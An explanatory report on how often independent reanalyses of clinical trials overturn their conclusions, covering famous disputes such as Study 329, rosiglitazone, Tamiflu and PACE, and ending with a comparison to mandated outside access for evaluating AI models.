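The audits confirmed all 30 trials, but a sample that small could easily miss a low rate of overturned conclusions. If reanalysis would overturn 5% of trials, the chance of finding none in a sample of 30 would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. That chance falls to 5% when the true rate is 9.5%, which is therefore the upper 95% confidence limit. If the trial with the unexplained adjustment counts as overturned, the limit rises to about 14%.

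A limit of 9.5% is reassuring compared with the survey's 35%. If the true rate in the audited trials had been 35%, the chance of 30 confirmations in a row would have been about one in 400,000. But if reanalysis overturned nearly one trial in 10, doctors would still be relying on many wrong conclusions, and it would take a much larger audit to rule that out.

The confidence limit also allows only for chance, and only in trials whose teams shared their data. The auditors never saw usable data for 198 of the 229 trials they requested (86%). Of the 37 trials in the two general journals, Naudet and colleagues fully reproduced 14 and had no usable data for 20. The share reproduced would have been 38% if all 20 had failed and 92% (34 of 37) if all 20 had passed.

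Failing to reproduce a number is less serious than overturning a conclusion, as the suicide-prevention trial showed. The share of trials whose conclusions would be overturned could be anywhere from zero to 57%. The upper figure assumes that reanalysis would overturn the conclusions of all 20 missing trials and the one with the unclear method.

The reasons investigators gave make the worst case unlikely. For nine of the 20 trials in the two general journals, the authors never answered or stopped answering after agreeing to help. Two teams sent files with too little explanation for the auditors to use them. One team, which had run two of the trials, wanted about £600 to prepare the data, but the auditors declined to pay because other teams had shared for free. Another team was still discussing terms when time ran out. Requests for the remaining six trials were refused, two of them for personal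 reasons such as sick leave.

Siebert and colleagues did not get the data from 52 drug trials. The companies' reasons included extension studies that were still running, for 13 trials, and confidentiality, for nine. Some companies decided that the reanalysis lacked scientific merit, although a journal had already reviewed and accepted the plan. Forty of the 52 trials belonged to companies with a public data-sharing policy.

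None of this suggests that investigators were mostly hiding bad results, but Naudet and colleagues acknowledge that authors who are confident in their findings may share data more readily. Even a moderate tendency to do so would matter, because auditors can't get data from most trials. Suppose reanalysis would overturn 5% of trials whose teams share data and 20% of the rest. If teams shared data from only 14% of trials, the overall rate would be about 18%, but audits would find about 5%.

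Siebert and colleagues count every trial without data as not reproducible, so their headline result is that only 10 of 62 trials (16%) were reproduced. This is a fair measure of what an outsider can verify, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that the other 84% failed, because nobody could test them.

### What the platforms' own trials show

An audit of trials on the data-sharing platforms would largely avoid the problem of unavailable data, because the sponsors have already agreed in principle to share. Naudet's group began such an audit with a random sample of 62 large trials from CSDR, Vivli and YODA, and data holders agreed to provide data for about 90% of them. As before, the group planned to give an analyst the data and protocol without the published results.

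The group did not finish reanalysing its sample. Naudet, in *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research*, blames slow peer review of the plan and delays in signing contracts, made worse by the pandemic. The group withdrew its data requests in early 2024, after reanalysing 21 trials: all six in the sample from YODA, 15 of those from Vivli and none of the 22 from CSDR.

Eighteen of the 21 reanalyses (86%) reached the original conclusion on the first attempt. The other three were waiting for a second statistician to check them, and Naudet expected that check to raise the share. In the audit of European approvals, a second look had resolved every disagreement. If all three were confirmed as contradictions, they would be the first this group had found in a sample chosen in advance.

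Adding these 21 trials to the 30 from the completed audits gives 51. If none of the three disputed conclusions is overturned, the upper limit on the share overturned drops to about 6%. If all three are overturned, the observed share is 6% and the upper limit is about 15%. The estimate therefore depends more on the three unfinished checks than on all four surgical trials.

Joseph Ross, who helps lead YODA, said in an April 2024 review of the project's first ten years that replication studies "have supported – not undermined" the original trials. This agrees with the audits, but his slides do not include the number of replications, and only one of the first 26 papers from YODA was a reanalysis. Because Johnson & Johnson funds YODA, a count of the replications and their results would be more persuasive than a general statement.

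Nobody seems to have completed a larger audit since 2022, and more recent work mostly concerns single trials. At a 2025 event in Göttingen, for example, participants tried to reproduce the findings of one randomised trial. Its data came without a dictionary explaining the columns, so the organiser had to write one, according to slides from the University of Zurich (2026). The slides conclude that such work is feasible and can reveal discrepancies worth investigating. Burgwinkel and colleagues, who set out to reproduce a prominent rectal cancer trial, say that few independent teams have reproduced complex trial analyses.

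### What a successful reproduction can miss

Another difference is that the audits by Naudet and colleagues and by Bergeat and colleagues repeated the original investigators' methods, while most of the reanalyses in the 2014 survey changed them. So the gap between the audits (none in 30) and the survey (13 in 37) reflects the type of test as well as the choice of trials, and no study has separated the two effects.

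Repeating the original analysis of the hypothetical blood-pressure trial would have confirmed its results, because the totals were correct under the paper's own rule for counting strokes. Only a reanalysis that counted every stroke would have cast doubt on the new pill.

In one of the four surgical trials, for example, the investigators had no result on the main outcome for 115 of the 203 patients, so they analysed only the other 88. Bergeat and colleagues did the same and obtained the same answer, so the trial counts as fully reproduced. But whether a comparison that lacks more than half of its patients can be trusted depends on why they were missing. The published result could be badly wrong, despite being reproducible, if patients who did badly on one treatment were more likely to drop out.

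A paper can also be misleading when its calculations are correct. In one of the esketamine trials, the higher dose did not show a statistically significant benefit, so under the protocol the investigators should not have tested the lower dose. They still reported a favourable figure for the lower dose and described the study as supporting the drug. Siebert and colleagues recorded the trial as successfully reproduced, but they also classed the paper as spin, meaning that its presentation made the treatment look better than the results justified.

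The form of the data also limits what an analyst can find. Of the 19 data sets that Naudet and colleagues received from trials published in the two general journals, 17 were ready for analysis. Someone had already decided which events counted as a relapse or a side effect, removed apparent errors and sorted the answers into categories. Naudet and colleagues point out that such decisions can change a trial's result, and that they probably had little chance of reaching a different conclusion because they started with data in which these decisions had already been made. The reanalysis that contradicted the antidepressant trial started from the case report forms, on which clinic staff record what happens to each patient.

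Even those forms can contain false information. According to the University of Zurich's slides, data reuse generally assumes that the original team recorded everything correctly. If a nurse entered a stroke as a fall, or an investigator invented patients, the original analysis and every reanalysis would include the false records. An analyst who checked for implausible patterns might find them in invented data, but rerunning the main analysis would not reveal them.

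Both kinds of check also fail to correct flaws in a trial's design. A company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival, or stop the trial before a slow side effect had time to appear. An outsider with the full data could criticise these choices, but could not calculate what a better trial would have found. The audits also covered only primary outcomes, and Naudet and colleagues warn that secondary and safety outcomes may be harder to reproduce.

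A regulator has often repeated a drug trial's main analysis before any outsider asks for the data. The US Food and Drug Administration routinely obtains patient-level data and reruns companies' analyses before deciding whether to approve a drug, though the European Medicines Agency does not. Companies that expect this check have good reason to get their calculations right, which may partly explain why their trials reproduce so well. Trials that university investigators run on their own initiative do not go through this check, and in the surgical audit their authors were among those who hardly ever supplied data.

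The audit of European approvals came closest to testing how the choice of analysis affects a trial's conclusion, because its analyst had to design an analysis from the protocol. In half of the trials the first attempt was inconclusive, and the analyst then revised the analysis to follow the company's plan more closely. That was a sensible way to check whether the company had done what it said it would do. To learn how often a trial's conclusion depends on the choice of method, researchers would have to give a random sample of trials to several analysts, let each choose a defensible approach, and report all the results. Nobody appears to have done this for clinical trials.

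## What did the most consequential reanalyses find, and how did their authors get the data?

Most of the best-known corrections of clinical trials depended on data that the holders had refused to release, or had released only under legal or political pressure. Very few came from ordinary requests to data-sharing platforms. But a long fight over data helps make a case famous, so these cases show that holders sometimes have to be forced to release data, but not how often.

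Only the paroxetine and PACE disputes centre on reanalyses of single trials. The studies of rosiglitazone, rhBMP-2 and oseltamivir each pooled many trials of one product to test what doctors believed about it.

### Paroxetine in adolescents

Study 329 compared paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil and Seroxat, with an older drug, imipramine, and with a placebo in 275 adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, paid for it. In 2001 Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors reported that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective. In 2002 a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called it a failed trial because neither drug had beaten the placebo by a statistically significant margin, according to *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015). American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine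 prescriptions for children and adolescents that year.

Outsiders got the evidence in stages. New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, and the settlement required the company to post summary results of its trials online. Other lawsuits brought out internal documents. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, these showed that a medical communications company had drafted the 2001 paper. The paper's authors deny that anyone ghostwrote it.

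GSK later supplied the patient-level records by agreement. In June 2013 the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials initiative asked GSK whether it would correct the paper, and GSK did not offer to. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues therefore reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). GSK approved their analysis plan in just over five weeks and gave them the coded data through its online portal. They had to negotiate further for the case report forms, which ran to about 77,000 pages.

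The team followed the trial's original protocol to test whether the drugs worked. Scores on the main depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to a patient, so paroxetine's 1.6-point advantage over placebo was too small to matter, and it could have been due to chance (p = 0.20). The only statistically significant results in the 2001 paper came from four measures that the protocol did not mention.

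These efficacy figures matched those in GSK's internal report, so nobody needed patient-level data to discover that the drug had failed. The records mattered much more for the count of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour.

| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper of 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
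| Reanalysis of 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company's coding system had put most suicidal events under "emotional lability", a term for unstable moods. The reanalysts recoded the events from the trial doctors' original wording, without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also counted events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small numbers, gives p = 0.21 for 5 against 1 and p = 0.02 for 11 against 2, so chance could easily explain the first difference but less easily the second. Le Noury and colleagues ran no such tests on harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret the results. They acknowledged that other analysts might classify some cases differently.

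The work was slow because the team could view the forms only on a remote desktop, and in practice only one person could do the checking. The team therefore checked the forms of only 93 patients, nearly all of whom had dropped out or become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing. For the 31 of these patients who took paroxetine, the forms recorded 159 adverse events, but the company listed only 136.

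Nine of the original authors replied in a letter, which Healy (2015) reprinted in *Study 329* with his own answer. They wrote that they had added the extra measures before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug, because specialists had lost confidence in the main scale for young people. They also objected that the reanalysts demanded statistical proof of benefits but not of harms. Healy, one of the reanalysts, answered that GSK had never produced evidence of when or why the measures were added, despite repeated requests. He and his colleague Jon Jureidini had a competing interest, since both had worked as experts for lawyers suing the company.

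The reanalysis probably changed few prescriptions, because regulators had acted long before. In 2004 the FDA ordered all antidepressants to carry its strongest type of warning, about suicidal behaviour in young people. GSK told Quartz, for its article *Science said a popular antidepressant was safe for teens*, that the risk was already widely known. The company had also agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents.

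The journal took much longer to act. It attached an expression of concern to the 2001 paper on 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer had not shown that a journal article was a consumer good. The journal's review was still open the following month, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026). Researchers who pool antidepressant trials must still decide how to handle such papers. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how much older trials with serious data problems affect the overall estimates.

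Study 329 is a weaker argument for sharing every trial's records than its fame suggests. Zarin and Tse, who worked on the main US trial registry, concluded in *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* (2016) that registration and posted summary results might have exposed most of the problems with paroxetine's trials in children. Patient-level records were essential only for finding the misclassified suicidal events, and the analysis-ready files that most sharing proposals call for would not have revealed those events.

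### Rosiglitazone and heart risk

Results in the online register that GSK had to set up after the New York lawsuit soon raised doubts about another of its drugs, rosiglitazone (Avandia), which lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Its annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic pooled summary results from 42 trials, many of them unpublished, and found that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%).

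An FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased heart risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of its drug class. The FDA added a boxed warning in 2007 and later restricted sales to certain mail-order pharmacies. MJA's *News briefs* (2020) reports that Europe suspended the drug. From 2008 the FDA also asked makers of new diabetes drugs for evidence that they did not endanger the heart, so the 2007 analysis affected many drugs besides rosiglitazone.

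The 2007 result was fragile because few patients in these trials had heart attacks. In a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, 15 had no major heart events and 21 had events in only one treatment group, according to *Bayesian Random-Effects Meta-Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*. If one group has no events, the odds ratio is either zero or undefined. Analysts must then leave the trial out or add a small number, such as 0.5, to each count. With other corrections of this kind, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant, as *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes.

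GSK's main defence was its own trial, RECORD, with 4,447 patients. Rosiglitazone made almost no difference to the combined rate of hospital admission and death from heart and circulatory disease (hazard ratio 0.99, where 1 means no difference). But the result for heart attacks alone was inconclusive, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. The FDA then asked for an independent re-examination of RECORD, in which Duke University researchers confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. The FDA lifted its restrictions in 2013.

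Outsiders analysed the patient-level records from the rosiglitazone trials only after GSK opened them to requests on CSDR. A Yale team that included YODA's Joseph Ross obtained data from 33 trials with 21,156 patients. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) reported that the drug raised the combined odds of a heart attack, heart failure or death by 33% (95% confidence interval 9% to 61%). Most of the increase came from heart failure, whose odds rose by 54%. The odds of a heart attack rose by 17%, which chance could explain.

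The raw totals seem to contradict this. Of the 11,837 patients on rosiglitazone, 274 (2.3%) had one of these events, compared with 219 of the 9,319 others (2.4%). But adding up patients across trials can mislead when the trials differ. If the short trials, in which few people had time to fall ill, gave rosiglitazone to most of their patients, they would add thousands of healthy people to the rosiglitazone total and hide a higher risk within each trial. The team avoided this by comparing the groups within each trial before combining the results.

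The patient-level records also showed that the company's summaries were unreliable. In 26 of 29 trials, the Yale team found more heart attacks in the records than earlier analysts had found in the summaries, and in five trials it found fewer cardiovascular deaths. The 2020 study supported the original alarm but shifted the emphasis from heart attacks to heart failure, a danger researchers had already reported in 2007. Few doctors still prescribed rosiglitazone by 2020, so the study, despite its better data, affected practice much less than the 2007 analysis had.

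### A bone-growth protein and two independent teams

YODA's first project concerned rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow. Surgeons use it to fuse vertebrae without taking a bone graft from the patient's hip. Medtronic sells it as Infuse, and the original papers on the company's trials reported hardly any complications. Researchers who later reviewed public data suggested that the true risk was 10 to 50 times higher, according to *Failure or success of search strategies to identify adverse effects*.

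In August 2011 Medtronic agreed to give YODA all its data on the product, and it paid for the project. It did this without a court order, while a US Senate committee was investigating its payments to surgeons who had written up its trials. YODA then commissioned reviews from the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University. Both teams received the same records, covering 17 trials and 2,091 patients, and neither knew the other's methods or findings until both had published in June 2013.

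Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) compared the two teams' results in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews*. York combined all types of operation, while Oregon analysed most outcomes separately for surgery from the front of the spine and surgery from the back.

| Outcome, rhBMP-2 compared with controls | York, all operations | Oregon, from the front | Oregon, from the back |
|---|---|---|---|
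| Successful fusion (relative rate) | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) | 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Disability, 0–100 scale (lower is better) | −3.5 (−6.5 to −0.5) | −7.4 (−14.0 to −0.7) | −2.0 (−4.9 to 0.9) |
| Cancer up to 24 months (relative rate) | not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00), all operations | same figure |
| Cancer up to 48 months (relative rate) | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95), all operations | same figure |

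York and Oregon had similar estimates for fusion, although York found a statistically significant benefit and Oregon did not. Oregon's estimate for surgery from the back was slightly higher than York's overall figure, and was less certain only because Oregon had divided the patients into smaller groups. Their cancer estimates at 48 months were also nearly the same.

York and Oregon disagreed mainly over how to advise doctors. York judged the reduction in pain too small to matter and the evidence on cancer inconclusive, and wanted surgeons to explain this so that patients could choose. Oregon found it hard to identify any patients who clearly should receive the product. Low and colleagues, who include YODA's leaders and a member of each review team, treat such differences as a reason to let several groups analyse the same data. The differences also show that an independent review may not settle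 a question, even when the reviewers have all the records.

Medtronic maintained that the product was safe and effective for its approved uses, and the product stayed on the market. Surgeons had already begun to use it less after the criticism in 2011, so it is hard to tell how much the two reviews affected its use.

### Oseltamivir and the missing flu trials

Governments spent heavily on stockpiles of oseltamivir, the flu drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu, partly because they expected it to prevent serious complications. The main evidence for this was a 2003 analysis of ten Roche trials, which reported that the drug cut hospital admissions by more than half. Eight of the ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed this out to Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence and had relied on that analysis.

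The reviewers spent more than three years trying to get the trial reports. Roche first offered data under a confidentiality agreement, which the reviewers refused to sign. They obtained parts of the reports from the European Medicines Agency through freedom-of-information requests, while *The BMJ* campaigned for the data's release and published the reviewers' correspondence with Roche. Roche released its reports in 2013.

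*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) is based on clinical study reports, the long documents that companies prepare for regulators. These reports contain far more detail than a journal article but not the electronic patient records. In adults, oseltamivir shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence that the drug prevented pneumonia. For every 28 adults treated, one extra person had nausea, and for every 22, one extra vomited.

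Roche rejected the conclusions. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues, funded by a grant from the company, published an analysis in *The Lancet* of patient-level data from nine trials. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 0.6% of those on oseltamivir went to hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo. These percentages represent only 9 and 22 people.

The two groups differ mainly on which patients to count. Dobson and colleagues counted patients with laboratory-confirmed flu because oseltamivir isn't expected to help people who have something else. The Cochrane team counted everyone treated because doctors often prescribe the drug without a test. It also argued that oseltamivir may weaken the antibody response used to confirm an infection. If so, some treated patients with flu would be left out of the confirmed group, making the comparison with placebo unfair.

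According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, the two sides agreed by 2016 that oseltamivir shortens symptoms by up to a day. No randomised trials could be pooled to show whether it prevents severe outcomes, but the paper still recommended stockpiles because observational studies suggested fewer deaths among severely ill patients. The World Health Organization moved oseltamivir to a lower tier of its essential medicines list in 2017. The Cochrane review therefore weakened the case for using the drug widely in healthy people, but it did not end the argument over its use in pandemics.

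### The PACE trial

PACE, the most bitterly disputed of these cases, tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis, in 641 British patients. All four groups received specialist medical care, and three also received one other treatment each: cognitive behavioural therapy, a programme of gradually increasing exercise, or advice on staying within their energy limits. In 2011 Peter White and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that the behavioural therapy and the exercise programme each moderately reduced fatigue and improved physical function. In 2013 they reported that 22% of patients in each of those two groups had recovered, compared with 7% on medical care alone.

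Many patients distrusted these results because the investigators had changed the definition of recovery after publishing their protocol. In March 2014 Alem Matthees, an Australian patient, used Britain's freedom-of-information law to request the data needed to apply the original definition. Queen Mary University of London refused, and when the Information Commissioner ordered it to release the data, it spent more than £200,000 on an appeal. A tribunal rejected the appeal in August 2016, and the university released the anonymised records the following month.

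Carolyn Wilshire of Victoria University of Wellington published a reanalysis with Matthees and two colleagues in 2017. By the original definition, 7% of patients had recovered with behavioural therapy, 4% with exercise and 3% with medical care alone. Chance could explain these differences.

The investigators had also changed their measure of improvement. By the published measure, about 60% of patients improved with either treatment and 45% with medical care alone. When the investigators applied the protocol's stricter measure in 2016, the figures were about 20% and 10%. They considered this difference statistically significant, but Wilshire and colleagues argued in 2018 that it was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the protocol.

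The critics' best argument is that a patient could get worse during the trial and still meet the physical function part of the revised definition of recovery. Patients could enter the trial with a score as high as 65 out of 100, but the revised definition required only 60, down from 85 in the protocol. The critics add that patients and therapists knew who was receiving which treatment, which can affect how people rate their own fatigue, and that more objective measures, such as fitness and employment, showed little or no benefit.

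The investigators answer that they made the changes before examining the outcome data, and that the trial's oversight committee had approved the changes to the main outcomes. They say there is no agreed definition of recovery, and that a threshold of 85 would have excluded much of the general population. They also object that sorting patients into "improved" and "not improved" discards information and makes a real effect harder to detect. The average benefit remained on the original scales, and they point out that other trials have found similar effects.

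The reanalysis seriously undermined the claim that the treatments helped patients recover. It did much less to undermine the claim that patients' ratings of themselves improved modestly on average, and the two sides still disagree about how much weight such ratings deserve in an unblinded trial. In 2021 England's NICE stopped recommending graded exercise and kept behavioural therapy only as support for people living with the illness. NICE had reviewed many trials besides PACE and rated most of the evidence as low or very low quality, so the released data were probably only one influence. White and dozens of other specialists published a detailed objection to NICE's methods in 2023.

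### How patient-level records expose invented data

Both sides in all these disputes treated the underlying records as genuine. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, studied how often trial data are false. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), he examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought false data had fatally flawed it.

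| Material Carlisle could examine | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-level records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Manuscript only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the two groups were not selected in the same way. At first the journal asked for records when a manuscript looked suspicious, and from 2019 it also asked for them routinely for trials from several countries. False data were therefore probably more common in the 153 trials than in the rest. Carlisle also made the judgements himself, and official investigations have not confirmed most of them. If he was right, at least 14% of all the submitted trials contained false data, and the share would be about 44% if false data were as common in the trials whose records he never saw as in the 153.

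Some signs of fabrication are visible in an ordinary paper. A table may match one from an earlier article, a percentage may be impossible for the stated number of patients, or the groups may be more alike at the start than random assignment would normally make them.

Other signs appear only in the records. Suppose someone recruits 500 people for the blood-pressure trial and copies every row of the data to make 1,000. The averages and percentages stay the same, so the published table looks normal, but anyone who sorts the rows will find the pairs. Invented measurements tend to end in some digits too often, because people are bad at making up random numbers. Real measurements are related to one another, as height is to weight, and a forger who fills in each column separately may fail to reproduce that relationship. Records can also show events in an impossible order, such as a patient dying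 before joining the trial.

Several of these signs turned up in trials of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that many people took for COVID-19. In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his colleagues posted a paper that seemed to show about 90% fewer deaths among treated patients. Jack Lawrence, then a medical student in London, noticed that parts of the text were copied. The team had put its data on a file-sharing site behind a paywall and a password. Lawrence paid the fee and guessed that the password was 1234.

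Lawrence and several experienced data checkers found at least 79 records that appeared to be copies of others, as well as patients who had died before the trial began. The website that hosted the paper withdrew it in July 2021. In a smaller Lebanese trial, the checkers found the details of 11 patients repeated throughout the file. The trial's researchers said they had used the wrong file by mistake, and the journal retracted the paper.

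These trials had already influenced larger analyses. Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool and his colleagues had pooled the available trials and found 56% fewer deaths with ivermectin. When they excluded the suspect studies, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. In 2021 Lawrence and colleagues recommended in *Nature Medicine* that anyone pooling trials of COVID-19 treatments should request and examine the patient-level data. Larger trials provided more direct evidence on whether ivermectin worked. One with 1,358 patients in Brazil reported in 2022 that the drug did not significantly reduce hospital admissions.

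### Compulsion or ordinary requests

Few of these analysts got their data simply by filling in a form.

| Case | Route to the data | Kind of data | Did anyone compel release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosiglitazone, 2007 | Lawsuit that led to a public register | Summary results | Yes |
| PACE, 2016 | Freedom-of-information request and tribunal | Patient-level | Yes |
| Trials sent to *Anaesthesia*, 2017–2020 | Journal demand before publication | Patient-level | Yes, as a condition of consideration |
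| Oseltamivir, 2014 | Freedom-of-information requests, then company release | Study reports | Partly |
| rhBMP-2, 2013 | Company agreement | Patient-level | No, but the Senate was investigating |
| Paroxetine, 2015 | Company portal, then negotiation | Patient-level and case report forms | No, but lawsuits had exposed other documents |
| Rosiglitazone, 2020 | Ordinary platform request | Patient-level | No |
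| Ivermectin, 2021 | File posted by the trial's authors | Patient-level | No |

In four of the eight cases, all or part of the data was released under compulsion, and in two more the company cooperated under legal or political pressure. Only the 2020 rosiglitazone study used an ordinary platform request from start to finish, and it mainly refined the estimate of a known risk rather than overturning a conclusion. The paroxetine team also used a company portal, but its new findings on suicidal behaviour depended partly on forms it had to negotiate to get.

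Legal compulsion often produced less than patient-level data. The New York lawsuit led to a register of summaries, and the oseltamivir reviewers got study reports, but both were enough to change the debate. A recent dispute over Auvelity, a drug for depression, follows the same pattern. Kennedy's *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (November 2026) argued that a leading psychiatry journal had presented a trial as clearly positive when the FDA had judged it negative. Kennedy had spent more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings.

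Demands for data can also fail. *PLOS ONE*, which had published a study of PACE's cost-effectiveness, asked the authors to share the study's data under the journal's rules. They declined, and in 2017 the journal attached an expression of concern to the paper. A journal has the most power before it accepts a paper, when it can still refuse to publish, as *Anaesthesia* could.

Hand-picked cases can't show which route to the data works best. Journalists and campaigners remember the disputes that exposed a problem and forget the reanalyses that confirmed a trial, whether the data came from a forced release or a quiet request. The company platforms opened only in 2013, too late for several of these disputes, and researchers still seldom use them to check a trial's conclusion. If 5% of the estimated 35 to 150 such attempts overturned the conclusion, there would be only about two to eight corrections.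 There could therefore be few famous corrections from platforms simply because few researchers have used them to check trials.

The cases show that voluntary access can fail for important trials. Matthees would probably not have got the PACE data without a legal right to ask for them, because the university fought the request for more than two years. A willing sponsor can be faster than a legal request, since Medtronic delivered its records about four months after agreeing to. To compare the routes properly, researchers would need a complete list of attempts to check trials over several years, including those that got no data and those that confirmed the original result, but nobody appears to have compiled one.

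## Would researchers use mandated access to AI models?

A law requiring AI developers to let outsiders examine their models would probably attract few requests at first, and most of those would not lead to a publication. Both happened with trial data. A similar EU law on data from large online platforms has also drawn far fewer applications than researchers said they would make. The comparison with trials is limited because outsiders can already learn a good deal about an AI model without permission, and a model may be out of date by the time they get permission.

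### What outsiders can examine now

Researchers can study how a released model behaves by using it. They can send it thousands of questions through a paid programming interface, and several developers give approved researchers free credit for this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Clinical trials offer nothing comparable, since an outsider without the records has only published averages to work with. Formal requests for AI access would therefore come mainly from people who need more than the public version, which should keep the number of requests down.

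A researcher who wants to look inside a model can download one with open weights, meaning its developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. As with open download of trial data, nobody reviews the project. The researcher can also keep the same version indefinitely, so others can repeat the work. But the companies with the strongest models keep their weights private, and a weakness in an open model may not exist in a closed one.

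A few specialist organisations test closed models before release, usually under individual contracts with the developers. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can influence the timing, the scope and what the testers publish. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI assured METR, another evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, somewhat as a drug company might tell a reanalyst that the answer agrees with its own records.

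### What the EU code means by "appropriate" access

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. Appropriate access can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", and Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not define these terms. But it does set a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, about four times as long as outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5.

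Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL) to make the standard more concrete. Each combines a degree of access to the model with a degree of disclosure about it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Matching term in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send it questions and read the answers, sometimes including its written reasoning | Minimal: for example, its standing instructions and a list of its safeguards | "Best practice" |
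| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word, and retrain the model on their own examples | Substantial: for example, how the company ran its own tests and how well its safeguards perform | "The state of the art" |
| AL3, "white-box" | Read and change the model's internal states, and control how retraining works | Comprehensive: for example, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | "More innovative" |

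The match with the code's terms is the researchers' own interpretation. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large improvements in ability, and AL3 for the biggest advances or when the release decision depends on the results.

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Evaluators who can only read its answers would need to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing that one. With AL2 access, they could calculate its probability directly from the values the model assigns to each word.

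Even AL1 can go beyond public access, because it may include an unreleased model or a version without the usual safeguards. If a law covered only the ordinary version of a released model, few researchers would apply, since they can already test it.

Deeper access also carries more risk for developers. Evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, much as trial sponsors use secure workspaces, but Charnock and colleagues expect the safeguards to take up staff time.

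### What researchers say they want

Both of these 2026 papers call for deeper access, and their contributors include people from universities, policy institutes and testing organisations. Brundage and colleagues also recommend "safe harbours", legal protection for people who test models in good faith and follow established practice. Without this protection, some researchers may avoid trying to make a model misbehave, because doing so may break its terms of use.

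These papers are good evidence that specialists want more access, but weak evidence of how many people would apply for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already test models and would benefit from better terms. Not every author endorses every recommendation. Asking for a right also takes less effort than using it, as the EU's experience with online platforms has shown.

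### Europe's right to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers. Under Article 40, researchers apply to the company for data that anyone can see on its site. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their credentials and plans and, if satisfied, orders the company to hand over the data. The route through regulators opened on 28 October 2025 and is the closer parallel to mandated access to AI models.

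Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which oversees most of the largest platforms, surveyed 116 researchers in the spring of 2025. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) found that 103 of them expected to apply for data access within a year. They planned 602 applications, including 448 in the first six months.

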